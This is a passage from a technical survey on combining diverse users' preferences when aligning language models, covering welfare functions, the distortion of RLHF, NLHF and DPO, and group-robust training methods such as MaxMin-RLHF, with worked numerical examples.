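where W_k is the welfare of group k, p_k is its share and α ≥ 0 is the degree of inequality aversion. At α = 1 the formula breaks down, and the geometric mean, W_1^(p_1) × … × W_K^(p_K), takes its place. At α = 0 the score is average welfare, and as α grows without limit it approaches worst-group welfare. For any α in between, a small benefit to someone with utility u counts in proportion to u^(−α). Someone with half as much welfare as another person therefore counts twice as much at α = 1 and four times as much at α = 2.

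In the running example, moving from A towards C makes each member of the majority lose half as much as each member of the minority gains. The majority is four times as large, so the total loss is twice the total gain. The move is therefore worthwhile as long as a benefit to the minority counts more than twice as much as an equal benefit to the majority. That stops being true when (W_majority/W_minority)^α = 2. At α = 1, this happens when the majority has twice the minority's welfare, and the lottery that achieves this gives the majority 0.80 and the minority 0.40.

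| α | Best lottery | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always A | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 63% A, 37% C | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1/3 A, 2/3 C | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 13% A, 87% C | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 4.5 to 12.6 | Always C | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Approaching infinity | 10/11 C, 1/11 B | 0.636 | 0.636 | 0.636 |

Any α above 0 gives the minority something. C is the best choice over a wide range of α because going beyond it would hurt the majority so much, so people who disagree considerably about α could still agree on C.

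### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

All these rules require comparisons between people, but of different kinds. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, explains that the average depends on comparing gains and losses, while maximin depends on comparing levels. If the developer added 10 to all the minority's utilities, A would still have a higher average than C, but the majority would become the worst-off group, so maximin would select A instead of C. If the developer instead replaced everyone's utilities with their square roots, C would still be the single response with the highest minimum, but its average would be 0.82, above A's 0.80.

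This makes maximin look less demanding when the choice includes no lotteries, since it seems to need only a ranking of who is worse off. With lotteries, the advantage disappears, because expected utility assumes that the differences between one person's utilities are meaningful. Harsanyi shows that if those differences are meaningful and levels are comparable between people, then differences are comparable between people too.

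The rules between the average and maximin also need a meaningful zero. Adding 1 to everyone's utilities would not change the best lottery under the average or maximin, but at α = 1 it would change the best lottery from one third A and two thirds C to always A. Pairwise choices can't show where zero is, because they depend only on differences in utility.

Harsanyi thinks people compare the utility of others all the time, for example when deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. He argues that everyone's preferences follow the same psychological laws, so comparing another person's utility with our own means asking how we would feel with that person's circumstances, biology and life history. He accepts that the answers will often be wrong, particularly about people from very different cultures. This problem arises constantly for a chatbot with users around the world.

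Another approach is to give each person's best possible outcome a utility of 1 and their worst a utility of 0. Rawls considered this arbitrary, and Harsanyi agreed. This scaling treats a user who hardly cares which response they get the same as one who cares a great deal. Rawls instead compared people's income, wealth and opportunities rather than their utility, but these are poor measures of how well a response serves someone.

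### Groups and individuals

Rawls's least advantaged are a class, such as unskilled workers, rather than the single worst-off person. This gives some precedent for looking at group averages, but an average can hide people who are doing very badly. Always serving C gives the majority an average of 0.70. Suppose seven eighths of its members get 0.80 and the rest get nothing. Those who get nothing are 10% of all users, yet they belong to the better-off group. Maximin between the two groups would still give the minority more, even if all its members already had 0.60.

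Parfit's argument is about individuals, so it does not directly support averaging within groups and applying maximin only between them. One practical defence is that a developer may have thousands of comparisons from a group but only a few from each member, so the group's average is easier to estimate. Another defence is that consistently worse service for women or for a religious minority may be a form of discrimination, which is wrong for reasons beyond the harm to each person.

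Under a lottery, a group's average utility can also differ from what its individual members receive. Under the maximin lottery, a member of the majority who receives B gets zero utility. If the aim is to protect whoever receives the worst response, the developer should always serve C, which gives nobody less than 0.60. Applying the isoelastic formula to the utilities users actually receive, instead of to group averages, also favours always serving C for any α above about 0.42.

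Focusing on the worst-off individual also has problems. If one user gets no value from any response, maximin ranks all responses equally, though leximin would then consider the other users. A single mistaken rating could also determine which response everyone receives.

### Choosing consensus statements

Bakker and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, applied the isoelastic family to individuals in small groups. They recruited 3,211 people in Britain and put them in groups of four or five. Each person wrote an opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model with 70 billion parameters then used the opinions to draft 16 statements that the group might agree on. A reward model predicted how strongly each person would agree with each statement, and the isoelastic formula combined the predictions for each statement into a score. The participants then rated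 the statement that scored highest. Bakker and colleagues assumed that the predicted scores were comparable between people.

With α = 0, people preferred their favourite of the system's statements to their favourite of the other members' written opinions 65% of the time. The statements also reflected what the group had written, since people whose opinions the model had not seen agreed with them less, by about half a point on a seven-point scale.

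The researchers varied α by choosing statements for the highest average, the highest geometric mean or the highest minimum, and no method reliably beat the others on the measure it was meant to maximize. The only difference larger than chance was that choosing for the highest average produced higher minimum agreement than choosing for the highest minimum.

Bakker and colleagues suggest that statements with high average agreement also tended to please the strongest dissenters, in which case a higher α would change little. The model wrote all 16 drafts to find common ground, so most may have resembled C. Prediction errors may also have contributed, since the minimum depends on one person's predicted score while the average spreads the errors over the group.

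## Why comparisons do not reveal average welfare

A developer who decides to maximise average welfare has to estimate it, and comparisons do not contain enough information to do so, even with unlimited data from people who answer honestly. A choice between two responses shows which one a user prefers but very little about how strongly they prefer it, and average welfare depends on the strength of preferences.

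### One answer per user

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a developer could learn each person's utility gap by asking them to make the same comparison many times. At β = 4, a user who picks A over C 77% of the time must have a gap of about 0.3, because σ(4 × 0.3) is about 0.77. But a single answer is compatible with any gap, and asking thousands of people once each reveals only the average of their choice probabilities. The developer needs the average of their utility gaps, which can favour a different response because the logistic curve flattens at both ends.

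Take the running example, but suppose the minority makes up 36% of users instead of 20%. C now has a higher average than A, 0.664 against 0.640. Members of the majority prefer A to C by 0.3, and members of the minority prefer C to A by 0.6. At β = 4, the majority picks A 77% of the time and the minority 8% of the time, so A wins

0.64 × 0.77 + 0.36 × 0.08 ≈ 52% of comparisons.

The minority's preference is twice as strong as the majority's, but it moves their choices only about one and a half times as far from an even split.

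If everyone had the same tastes and preferred A to C by 0.02, A would also win 52% of comparisons, and it would be the better choice. When each user gives only one answer, the two populations produce the same data no matter how many users take part, so no method can choose correctly for both. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves a general version of this result for anonymous comparisons from two or more types of user.

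The problem is worse when people choose more reliably. People make fewer mistakes when they care more, so occasional mistakes provide information about how much they care. C has the higher average once the minority's share passes one third, but A keeps winning most comparisons until that share reaches 33.8% at β = 1 and 39% at β = 4. If everyone always picked the response they preferred, the comparisons would amount to an ordinary vote, and A would win until the minority reached 50%.

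Real datasets often contain close to one answer per user. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in January 2024, an average of fewer than three each (Aiyer and Shao, 2026, *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*).

### Bounding the loss

Gölz and colleagues measure how much this can reduce welfare. They divide the highest average welfare that any permitted lottery could deliver by the average welfare that a training method delivers with unlimited data. In the example with a 36% minority, always serving A gives a ratio of 0.664/0.640, or 1.04. A method's distortion is the largest such ratio over all possible populations, reference models and KL limits.

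To bound it, they replace the logistic curve with straight lines, because the average of a linear function depends only on the average of its inputs. Take one user and two responses, x and y, and let g = u(x) − u(y). The curve σ(βg) equals 1/2 at g = 0 and is steepest there. A straight line from that point to the curve's value at g = 1 is less steep. The two slopes are

steep = β/4,

shallow = σ(β) − 1/2 = (e^β − 1)/(2(e^β + 1)).

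At β = 4, they are 1 and 0.48. When g is positive, the curve lies below the steep line, and when g is negative, it lies below the shallow line. In both cases,

σ(βg) − 1/2 ≤ steep × u(x) − shallow × u(y).

This holds because utilities are never negative, so putting the larger slope on u(x) and the smaller one on u(y) can only increase the right-hand side. Swapping x and y gives a lower bound, so the curve lies between two linear expressions.

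Averaging over all users gives

(share of choices for x over y) − 1/2 ≤ steep × W(x) − shallow × W(y),

where W is average welfare. The inequality also holds if x and y are lotteries.

By definition, the NLHF lottery wins at least half the time against every permitted lottery, including the one with the highest average welfare. Such a lottery exists because the search is a symmetric game between two players who choose from the same convex set, and neither player can guarantee more than a tie. Putting NLHF in place of x and that best lottery in place of y makes the left-hand side at least zero, so

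0 ≤ steep × W(NLHF) − shallow × W(best),

W(best)/W(NLHF) ≤ steep/shallow = (β/2)(e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1).

| β | Chance of picking the worst possible response over the best | Bound on NLHF's distortion | Guaranteed share of the best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 2.07 | 48% |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 43% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 4.00 | 25% |

Gölz and colleagues consider the 4.6 row a plausible case and call its guarantee "quite reasonable". The bound does not depend on the number of responses, whereas in older models of voting, where people always choose what they prefer, distortion grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of options, even for rules that use lotteries. The bound also holds however the developer chooses which pairs people compare, as long as every pair sometimes comes up.

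A policy can have low distortion and still serve one group badly. In the original running example, with a 20% minority and β = 4, A is chosen over C 63% of the time and over B 79% of the time. NLHF therefore always serves A, which gives the highest possible average welfare but leaves the minority with nothing. Brodkey and colleagues seek the same distortion factor within each group, which requires a different kind of policy.

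### When every comparison is a coin toss

No method can guarantee a smaller factor from one comparison per user. Gölz and colleagues prove this by constructing a population whose choices reveal nothing. A small group of users gives one of many responses a utility of 1 and the rest 0. Everyone else gives that response 0 and each of the rest a small utility ε.

Nobody has a preference between two ordinary responses, so those comparisons are fair coin tosses. When the special response meets an ordinary one, the small group pulls the result one way and the large group pulls it the other way. The two cancel if the small group's share q satisfies

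q × (σ(β) − 1/2) = (1 − q) × (σ(βε) − 1/2).

At β = 4 and ε = 0.01, q is about 2%. The special response has an average utility of 0.0203 and each ordinary response 0.0098, a ratio of 2.07. Every comparison is now a fair coin toss, so the data are the same whichever response is special. With 100 responses, any method must give at least one of them a probability of 1% or less. If that response is the special one, the method would achieve less than half of the best possible average utility. As the number of responses grows and ε shrinks, the ratio approaches the factor in the NLHF bound, so NLHF is optimal in the worst case.

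The loss in this example is small because the utilities are tiny, but the same construction can produce a larger one. With ε = 0.3, it requires a small group of 36%, and the averages are 0.36 and 0.19. The ratio falls to 1.86, while the loss rises to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Collecting several comparisons per user could expose the special response, since the same people would keep choosing it. Gölz and colleagues show that this does not help methods that reject any response that loses to every other, such as NLHF and RLHF without a KL limit. A slight change to the population makes the special response lose narrowly to each of the others, so these methods reject it.

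### Where reward models do worse

Without a KL limit, RLHF chooses the response with the highest average win rate. Gölz and colleagues bound RLHF's distortion by applying the linear inequality twice, which gives the square of NLHF's factor, or about 4.3 at β = 4. They also show that RLHF's worst-case distortion is always higher than NLHF's and is at least about β when β is large. In their analysis, DPO has the same distortion as RLHF.

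A KL limit can make RLHF much worse. The following example adapts their construction to β = 4:

| Group | Share | Utility of F | Utility of G | Utility of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 94% | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Minority | 6% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose nearly all the comparisons involve H. G beats H 7.6% of the time, because of the minority, and F beats H 7.5% of the time. F beats G 69% of the time, but people rarely compare those two directly. A reward model assigns each response a single number, so it cannot match all three rates. It mainly fits the common pairs and therefore ranks G slightly above F.

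Now suppose the reference model gives F and G about equally often and almost never gives H. A KL limit of log 2 lets the developer serve either F or G nearly always, but not make H common. RLHF chooses G, and average welfare is about 0.06. Serving F would give about 0.235, almost four times as much. NLHF would choose F, because it uses the direct comparison between F and G.

The gap grows quickly with β. The majority picks H over both F and G almost every time, so the data barely reflect that it dislikes F less than G, and a very small minority can outweigh that difference. At β = 8, a similar example needs a minority of only 0.12%, and serving F would give about 100 times the average welfare of G. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in β. If the two responses in each pair are not drawn independently, the distortion can be unlimited. They note that Chatbot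 Arena fits the same kind of statistical model to its votes and deliberately shows new and highly ranked language models more often.

### When the comparisons match the reference model

The exponential result depends on most comparisons including a response that the reference model rarely gives. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the compared responses come from the reference model itself. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) address this question in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

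They study RLHF with reward clipping, which keeps the rewards within fixed limits. Their bound depends on B, an upper limit on the difference between a response's log-probability in the comparison data and its log-probability under the reference model. For what they call "a representative regime" of the KL penalty, they find distortion is of order β × B, ignoring logarithmic factors. When the two distributions match, distortion is of order β, which is the best possible up to a constant. In the example with F, G and H, B would be very large because H is common in the comparisons but very unlikely under the reference model.

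*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that RLHF does not usually break down just because users disagree. This answers the exponential result well for developers who can meet the newer paper's conditions. For example, Ouyang and colleagues' contractors ranked the model's own responses, which keeps the two distributions close. A developer who reuses comparisons between other models' responses may have a much larger B. The newer result also leaves a constant unspecified, so it does not show that RLHF matches NLHF's guarantee. The coin-toss construction still applies to both methods.

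### What the pooled fit favours

Aouad and colleagues examine who loses in ordinary training, which worst cases do not show. They find that when the features of the responses follow a normal distribution, the fitted reward points in the direction of a weighted average of users' preferences. A user's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over the comparisons, where p is the chance that the user picks the first response. For someone undecided between two responses, p(1 − p) is 0.25, and for someone who picks the same one 98% of the time, it is 0.02. Pooled training therefore gives the least weight to the people with the strongest preferences.

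In one example, utilities have no upper limit and β is 1. A response benefits 70% of users by 1 and harms the other 30% by M. The first group picks it 73% of the time, so it wins at least 51% of comparisons even if the second group never picks it. A model fitted to these comparisons favours the response however large M is, even though the response's average effect is negative when M exceeds 7/3.

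DPO can also make the opposite error and favour a response that nobody wants very much. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally common types of user who want summaries. The first type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values a short summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a long one at 0. The third values a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33 and medium ones 1, but medium wins slightly more than half of its comparisons against each, so DPO ranks it highest. Comparisons alone are not enough to distinguish a good compromise, such as C in the running example, from a mediocre one.

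The outcome can also depend on which alternatives people see. Shirali and colleagues estimated the utility of each answer to 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys for Republicans, Democrats and others. Showing some answers more often than others could change the pooled ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. The ranking by average utility does not depend on how often each answer is shown. However, the utilities came from a choice model fitted to survey answers, and nobody in the surveys compared chatbot responses.

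### Learning more from each user

One way around the problem is to assume more about how people differ. Aouad and colleagues assume that users' utilities for a response are spread symmetrically around the average, so for every user far below the average, another is equally far above it. The response that wins most comparisons in a pair then also has the higher average utility. Their sign estimator therefore chooses rewards that order as many pairs as possible the way people did, ignoring the size of the reward gap, while the standard fit tries to match the percentage of people who chose each response.

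With enough data, the sign estimator recovers the correct order. When utilities are weighted sums of features, its error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes eight times as much data. The researchers also tested it on simulated people modelled on real ones, without imposing symmetry. The angle between the estimated and true average preferences fell from 63° to 41°, and disagreement with the population's true ranking fell from 12% to 8%. But the symmetry assumption rules out a minority that cares intensely while the majority cares a little. In the example with a 36% minority, the sign estimator would choose A, as the standard fit does.

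Asking each user more than once requires no such assumption. In that example, a user who answered the A-or-C question twice would give the same answer 72% of the time. If everyone had the same mild preference for A, the figure would be 50%. Two answers per user can show that people differ, but not which side cares more. A population split 53% to 47%, with equally strong preferences on both sides, would produce the same 72% and the same 52% win rate for A. In that population, unlike in the example, A would have the higher average welfare.

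Shirali and colleagues use pairs of answers from the same person to estimate how much utility gaps vary, and then approximately correct DPO for that variation. In a small simulation, the correction moved the policy away from middling responses and towards those with the highest average utility.

Aiyer and Shao work out how many repetitions are enough. They use the fact that a user's utility gap equals

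(1/β) × [(p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + (p³ − q³)/3 + …],

where p is the user's chance of picking the first response and q = 1 − p. With d answers from a user, one of their methods estimates the first d terms without bias, and the terms it leaves out shrink exponentially as d grows. In the example with a 36% minority, this method puts C ahead of A only from the ninth answer onwards. In general, if Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that matters, the number of answers needed per user grows as log(1/Δ), and no method can do fundamentally better. A randomised version needs only a constant number on average, though it must ask some people many more. All of this assumes that each answer is a fresh draw. People who remember their last answer and repeat it would provide much less information.

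Knowing each user's type makes it possible to recover average welfare when the types are equally common. Suppose one person of every type answers each question. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of everyone picking the first response, as opposed to everyone picking the second, are e raised to the sum of the types' scaled utility gaps, so the unanimous cases are enough to recover the average. Shirali and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B with three simulated types who preferred different response lengths. The reward model's agreement with the true average rose from 89.6% to 93.9%, and the directly trained policy's rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. However, the improvement required more labels, because the researchers kept drawing new answers until the three types agreed.

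A further proof shows that, with more than three types, any such direct training objective can recover the best policy only if it discards every case of disagreement. Fitting a separate reward model to each type and averaging the results would use all the data but would require training more models. Either approach requires the developer to know or infer the types, which is itself a hard problem.

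Choices depend only on differences in utility, so even complete comparisons from every type would not show which type is worst off. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' utilities gives the same ranking for every set of utilities that fits the data. A maximin method therefore needs a further assumption about utility levels.

Other kinds of data could reveal strength of preference directly. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) asks people how much they would pay for a better response, but their answers also depend on how much money they have. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses the time people take to choose, since they tend to decide faster when they care more. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that response times can recover the population's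 average preference even from one anonymous choice per person. In its model, evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold, and a stronger preference reaches the threshold sooner. The basic result assumes that everyone has the same threshold, because otherwise a quick answer could reflect a lower threshold rather than a stronger preference. The method worked on simulated data and on an existing experiment about choices over time, but standard alignment datasets do not record response times.

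### Who gains and who loses

Wojtowicz and colleagues again treat utilities as weighted sums of features, and they assume that the model faces the same mix of questions in training and in use. They prove that, under these conditions, a model fitted to pooled comparisons gives each participant the expected welfare they would get if a randomly picked labeler chose the response to each question. If the only responses were A and C, with a 20% minority and β = 4, the model would choose A 63% of the time. The minority's welfare would be 0.22, compared with 0 if the developer then tuned the model to always choose A.

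People who resemble many of the labelers gain from this arrangement. The largest losses fall on a small group with a strong preference that most labelers mildly oppose, because a random labeler usually hardly cares about the issue. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that when labelers always choose what they prefer, this loss has no limit relative to the best possible average. One advantage of the arrangement is that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences.

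The researchers then estimated the preferences of 2,387 people from Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset and of participants in studies of kidney allocation, food donation and trolley problems. None of the four datasets showed the extreme pattern, and following a random participant's preferences lost only a limited part of the highest possible average welfare. People in the kidney and food studies disagreed mainly about how much things mattered, while those in the Community Alignment and trolley datasets disagreed about which option was better.

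Under pooled training, welfare varied widely among the Community Alignment participants, and some did worse than if the model had chosen between the two responses at random. Some also did worse than under random choice when the model followed the policy with the highest average welfare, which the researchers calculated from everyone's estimated utilities.

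## Training for the worst-served group

In 2024, two research teams proposed training methods that prioritise the worst-served group. One team fitted a separate reward model to each group and trained a single policy to raise whichever group's reward was lowest. The other kept direct preference optimization (DPO) but changed its loss. Both methods need to identify the worst-off group, and preference comparisons provide little information about that.

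### What pooling costs one group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, begin with a proof that one pooled reward model cannot match a group whose preferences are distinctive. The proof starts from the pooled comparison rate. With two groups, it differs from group k's own rate by

(1 − p_k) × (the difference between the two groups' rates).

In the running example at β = 4, the two groups pick A over C at rates of 77% and 8%, a gap of 69 percentage points. The pooled rate is therefore 55 points from the minority's rate (0.8 × 69) and only 14 from the majority's (0.2 × 69).

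The next step turns a distance between choices into a distance between rewards. Suppose the reward of a response is a weighted sum of fixed features, so that a vector of weights θ describes each group's preferences. A small change in θ can change choice probabilities only slightly, so two groups that choose very differently must have quite different weights. For any number of groups that do not overlap, Chakraborty and colleagues derive

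‖θ_pooled − θ_k‖ ≥ ε(1 − p_k)/(4D),

where D is the greatest possible length of a response's feature vector and ε measures how distinctive group k is. To calculate ε, take some other group j, measure how far k's choices are from j's, and subtract the distance from j to the farthest of the remaining groups. The bound applies only when ε is positive, which means that k must be the outlier.

A second result concerns the trained policy. The alignment gap is the reward, minus the KL penalty, that group k would get from its own ideal policy, less what it gets from the pooled one. The published bound is

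gap ≥ λ ε(1 − p_k)/(64 η² L D²),

where η is the weight of the KL penalty, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, and L is large if the policy gives any response a very low probability. The proof needs the square of the first bound but drops the square in its last line. The argument therefore supports only ε²(1 − p_k)² in the numerator, which is smaller.

The factor (1 − p_k) reflects the weaker influence of smaller groups on the pooled fit, but it rises only from 0.80 to 0.99 as a group's share falls from 20% to 1%, so it hardly distinguishes a small minority from a tiny one. It is also positive for a majority, even though pooled training with a loose KL limit gives the majority in the running example exactly what it wants. Because a language model assigns most possible texts a probability extremely close to zero, L is enormous and the guaranteed gap is negligible.

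Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but it compares the pooled policy with one built for group k alone. When groups want opposite things, every shared policy, including a maximin policy, serves some group worse than a policy built for that group alone. The theorem is therefore a reason to doubt pooled rewards, but not an argument for maximin. The proof also assumes unlimited data and a Bradley–Terry model that fits the pooled choices exactly. With three or more responses, an exact fit is often impossible, as the example with F, G and H showed.

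### One reward model per group

MaxMin-RLHF, the method that Chakraborty and colleagues propose, looks for the policy π that maximises

the smallest, over all groups k, of (average r_k under π) − η × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r_k is group k's reward. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Fit a separate reward model to each group's comparisons. If nobody recorded who belongs to which group, an algorithm can infer the groups from the choices.
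2. Estimate every group's average reward under the current policy and find the lowest.
3. Update the policy to raise that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty. The update uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
4. Return to step 2.

Suppose the fitted rewards in the running example equal the true utilities and the penalty is negligible. A policy that starts by always serving A gives the minority nothing, so the first updates all use the minority's reward and move probability towards B and C. Once the majority is worse off, the updates switch to the majority's reward. With small steps, the policy settles near the maximin lottery of 10/11 C and 1/11 B. By then, about 64% of the updates use the minority's reward, because B and C tie when that reward has a weight of 7/11.

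Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on GPT-2, which they trained to write film reviews. In their simulated data, 80% came from a majority that preferred positive reviews and 20% from a minority that preferred short ones. Pooled training produced positive but long reviews. Maximin training produced reviews that were both positive and short, so the majority still got what it wanted. But a review can easily be both, so the two groups' preferences hardly conflicted.

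The larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated the users. The users formed three pairs of groups with opposed preferences. In one pair, one group wanted answers that an elementary school child could follow, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. For this pair, the researchers first checked how well a pooled reward model predicted each group's choices. When the groups were equal in size, it was right 67% of the time for one group and 70% for the other. When the elementary school group was ten times as large, it was right 72% of the time for that group and 42% for the PhD group, which is worse than guessing.

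The researchers then trained policies and measured how often GPT-4, judging by each group's taste, preferred the policies' answers to the original model's. In the 10:1 row, the first group in each pair is the majority.

| Training | Child / PhD student | Concise / informative | Friendly / unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 1:1 | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |
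| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |

Compared with pooled training at 10:1, the minority gained 10 to 15 points and the majority lost nothing. But MaxMin-RLHF learned its rewards from equal numbers of users in each group, so part of that gain comes from better-balanced data. The fairer comparison is with pooled training at 1:1, where the gains range from about 1 to 8 points. The test had only 50 prompts, so one changed verdict moves a win rate by about two points, and most of these gains could be due to chance. Both groups in every pair also improved on the original model, so the test shows little about cases where one group can gain only at another's expense.

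*SharedRep-RLHF* measured how much worse MaxMin-RLHF performs when the worst-served group supplies little data. It used a version of the film review test in which the minority wanted reviews to be positive as well as short. Under MaxMin-RLHF, the minority's score fell from 0.673 when it supplied 20% of the data to 0.590 when it supplied 1%. Maximin training on the true rewards would have given it 0.808. Learning shared traits from everyone's data raised the minority's score to 0.725 at 20% and 0.687 at 1%.

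This approach did not always help. In a second test, on school mathematics problems, the majority wanted brief answers, the minority wanted detailed explanations in a Socratic style, and both cared about correctness. Sharing raised the minority's score when the minority made up 10% or less of the total (from 0.137 to 0.288 at 5%). Separate reward models did better at 15% (0.317 against 0.277) and at 20% (0.296 against 0.270), probably because the minority then had enough data to learn from, and sharing mixed in some of the majority's preferences.

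### Minimising the largest loss

The second founding method works without reward models. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, adapted it from group distributionally robust optimization, which other researchers had used to train image classifiers and language models on text about many topics. Ordinary training minimises a classifier's average error, which can be low even if the classifier fails on a rare kind of image. The robust version instead minimises the average loss on the worst mixture of the listed groups that might turn up later. A mixture's average loss is never higher than the largest group loss, so this means minimising the largest group loss. However, a big network can fit every training example, which brings all the training losses close to zero, so they no longer identify the group that will do badly on new data. Sagawa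 and colleagues, who studied the approach for image classifiers in 2019, therefore stressed regularisation, which limits how closely the network fits its training data.

In image classification, each image usually has one right label, so a model can have low loss on every group at once. People may disagree about which response to a prompt is better, and a shared policy then cannot predict everyone's preferences well.

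Ramesh and colleagues apply the idea to DPO. Group k's loss, L_k, is the average over its comparisons of

−log σ(η × [log(π(winner)/π_ref(winner)) − log(π(loser)/π_ref(loser))]).

The policy should make the largest L_k as small as possible, which is the same as

minimising over π the maximum over w of w_1 L_1 + … + w_K L_K,

where the weights w_k are at least 0 and add up to 1. This is a game in which one player picks the policy and an opponent puts weight on the groups it serves worst. Suppose the dataset has N comparisons, N_k of them from group k. Each training step has three parts:

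1. Draw a comparison at random from the whole dataset, and call its group k.
2. Multiply w_k by e^(s × (N/N_k) × loss), where s is a small step size and the loss is the one on this comparison. Then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the policy to lower the loss on this comparison, by an amount proportional to w_k × N/N_k.

The factor N/N_k corrects for group size. A group with 10% of the data comes up in one draw out of ten, but each of its draws counts ten times as much, so the weights depend on each group's past losses and not its size. If two groups start with equal weights and their losses stay at 0.9 and 0.5, then with s = 0.01 the first group has about 1.5 times the weight of the second after 100 steps and 7.4 times after 500.

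Ramesh and colleagues prove that after T steps, the expected worst-group loss exceeds the lowest possible one by an amount of order 1/√T, so halving the excess takes four times as many steps. The proof requires a convex loss, which a developer can get by training only the model's last layer. The full bound also contains the factor N/N_k, the inverse of the smallest group's share of the data, so halving that share doubles the number of steps needed. The bound concerns how long to train on a given dataset, not how much data to collect.

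In this method, the prompt includes the name or description of the user's group. Ramesh and colleagues prove that the best policy for the average is then also the best for the worst-served group, as in the running example when the model can tell the groups apart. The robust loss therefore doesn't have to trade off one group against another. It helps when a real model, with limited capacity, data and training time, learns some groups' preferences less well than others'.

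### Tests on synthetic groups and five countries

The synthetic experiments used two groups, 300 comparisons and a simple linear policy. Besides DPO, Ramesh and colleagues tried identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant with a squared loss meant to reduce overfitting. They compared the robust version of each method with the ordinary version and with a version that only corrected for group size.

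When the groups differed only in size (80% and 20%), the size correction did almost as well as the robust method. The robust method achieved a clearly lower worst-group loss when one group's preferences were also harder to learn. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the robust method offers no significant advantage when groups are similar in both size and difficulty.

To test this on real opinions, they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on survey answers from Nigeria (572 questions), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). Each prompt named the country. That country's most common answer counted as the winner, and a randomly chosen other answer as the loser. Over five runs, robust IPO had a lower worst-country loss, a higher worst-country accuracy and a smaller gap between the best and worst countries than ordinary IPO.

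The weights rose for the second and fifth groups, whose opinions the model had predicted worst before this stage of training. These were Egypt and Japan, if the groups are numbered in the order Ramesh and colleagues list the countries. Japan had the most data, so a correction for the amount of data alone would have lowered its weight. The test measures how well a model predicts each country's most common opinion, which is quite different from how well it would serve people there.

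### When a low loss is not high welfare

A group's loss measures how poorly the policy predicts its choices. Suppose A and C are the only responses in the running example, the policy cannot see the user's group, and the reference gives each response half the time. Making the policy favour A lowers the majority's loss and raises the minority's. The larger loss is smallest when the two are equal, which happens when the policy treats A and C as equally good. The robust policy therefore serves each response half the time, which gives the minority a welfare of 0.30. Always serving C would give the minority 0.60 and the majority 0.70. The same even split results whenever two groups prefer opposite responses, no matter how much more one of them cares.

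The synthetic experiments include a case of this kind. When one group was harder to learn than the other, robust IPO with one choice of features had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary IPO, but the responses it ranked highest were worse for the worst-served group, as measured by the true rewards. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to overfitting.

Noisy answers cause another problem. If members of one group pick their preferred response only 55% of the time, that group's loss can't fall below 0.688. Suppose a second group picks its preferred response 90% of the time. Predicting this accurately would reduce the second group's loss to 0.325, but the largest loss would still be 0.688. The policy can therefore minimise the largest loss while predicting that the second group picks its favourite only 50.3% of the time. Meanwhile, the weights keep moving towards the first group, even when its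 loss can't fall any further. In practice, the policy may learn a good deal about the second group's preferences before the weights shift, particularly if the step size is small.

MaxMin-RLHF has a similar weakness, because fitted rewards are utilities multiplied by comparison sharpness (β). Suppose the majority in the running example has β = 4 and the minority has β = 1, and the developer sets each group's lowest reward to 0. The majority's rewards for A, B and C are then 4, 0 and 2.8, and the minority's are 0, 1 and 0.6. The minority looks badly served even when it gets its favourite response, because its reward is only 1. Maximin on these rewards gives B 69% of the time and C 31%. The majority's true welfare is then 0.22 and the minority's is 0.88, so the majority becomes the worst-served group because the minority answered less consistently.

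*SharedRep-RLHF* states a lemma that suggests the same conclusion. In the lemma, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose ideal policy is most spread out over the responses. Noisy answers do produce spread-out policies. But the lemma cannot hold in general, because adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which group has the lowest reward without changing any group's ideal policy.

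Even when the losses are accurate, the objective depends only on the worst-served group. Ramesh and colleagues say it "might be overly conservative" and may lower average performance. They also describe a version that combines the aims of improving worst-group and average performance.

### Mixing policies

Comparisons do not fix the zero point of a reward, so a maximin method has to choose one for each group. In *MPO*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) point out that this choice can decide the outcome. If one group's rewards are lower than everyone else's for every response, the result depends almost entirely on that group.

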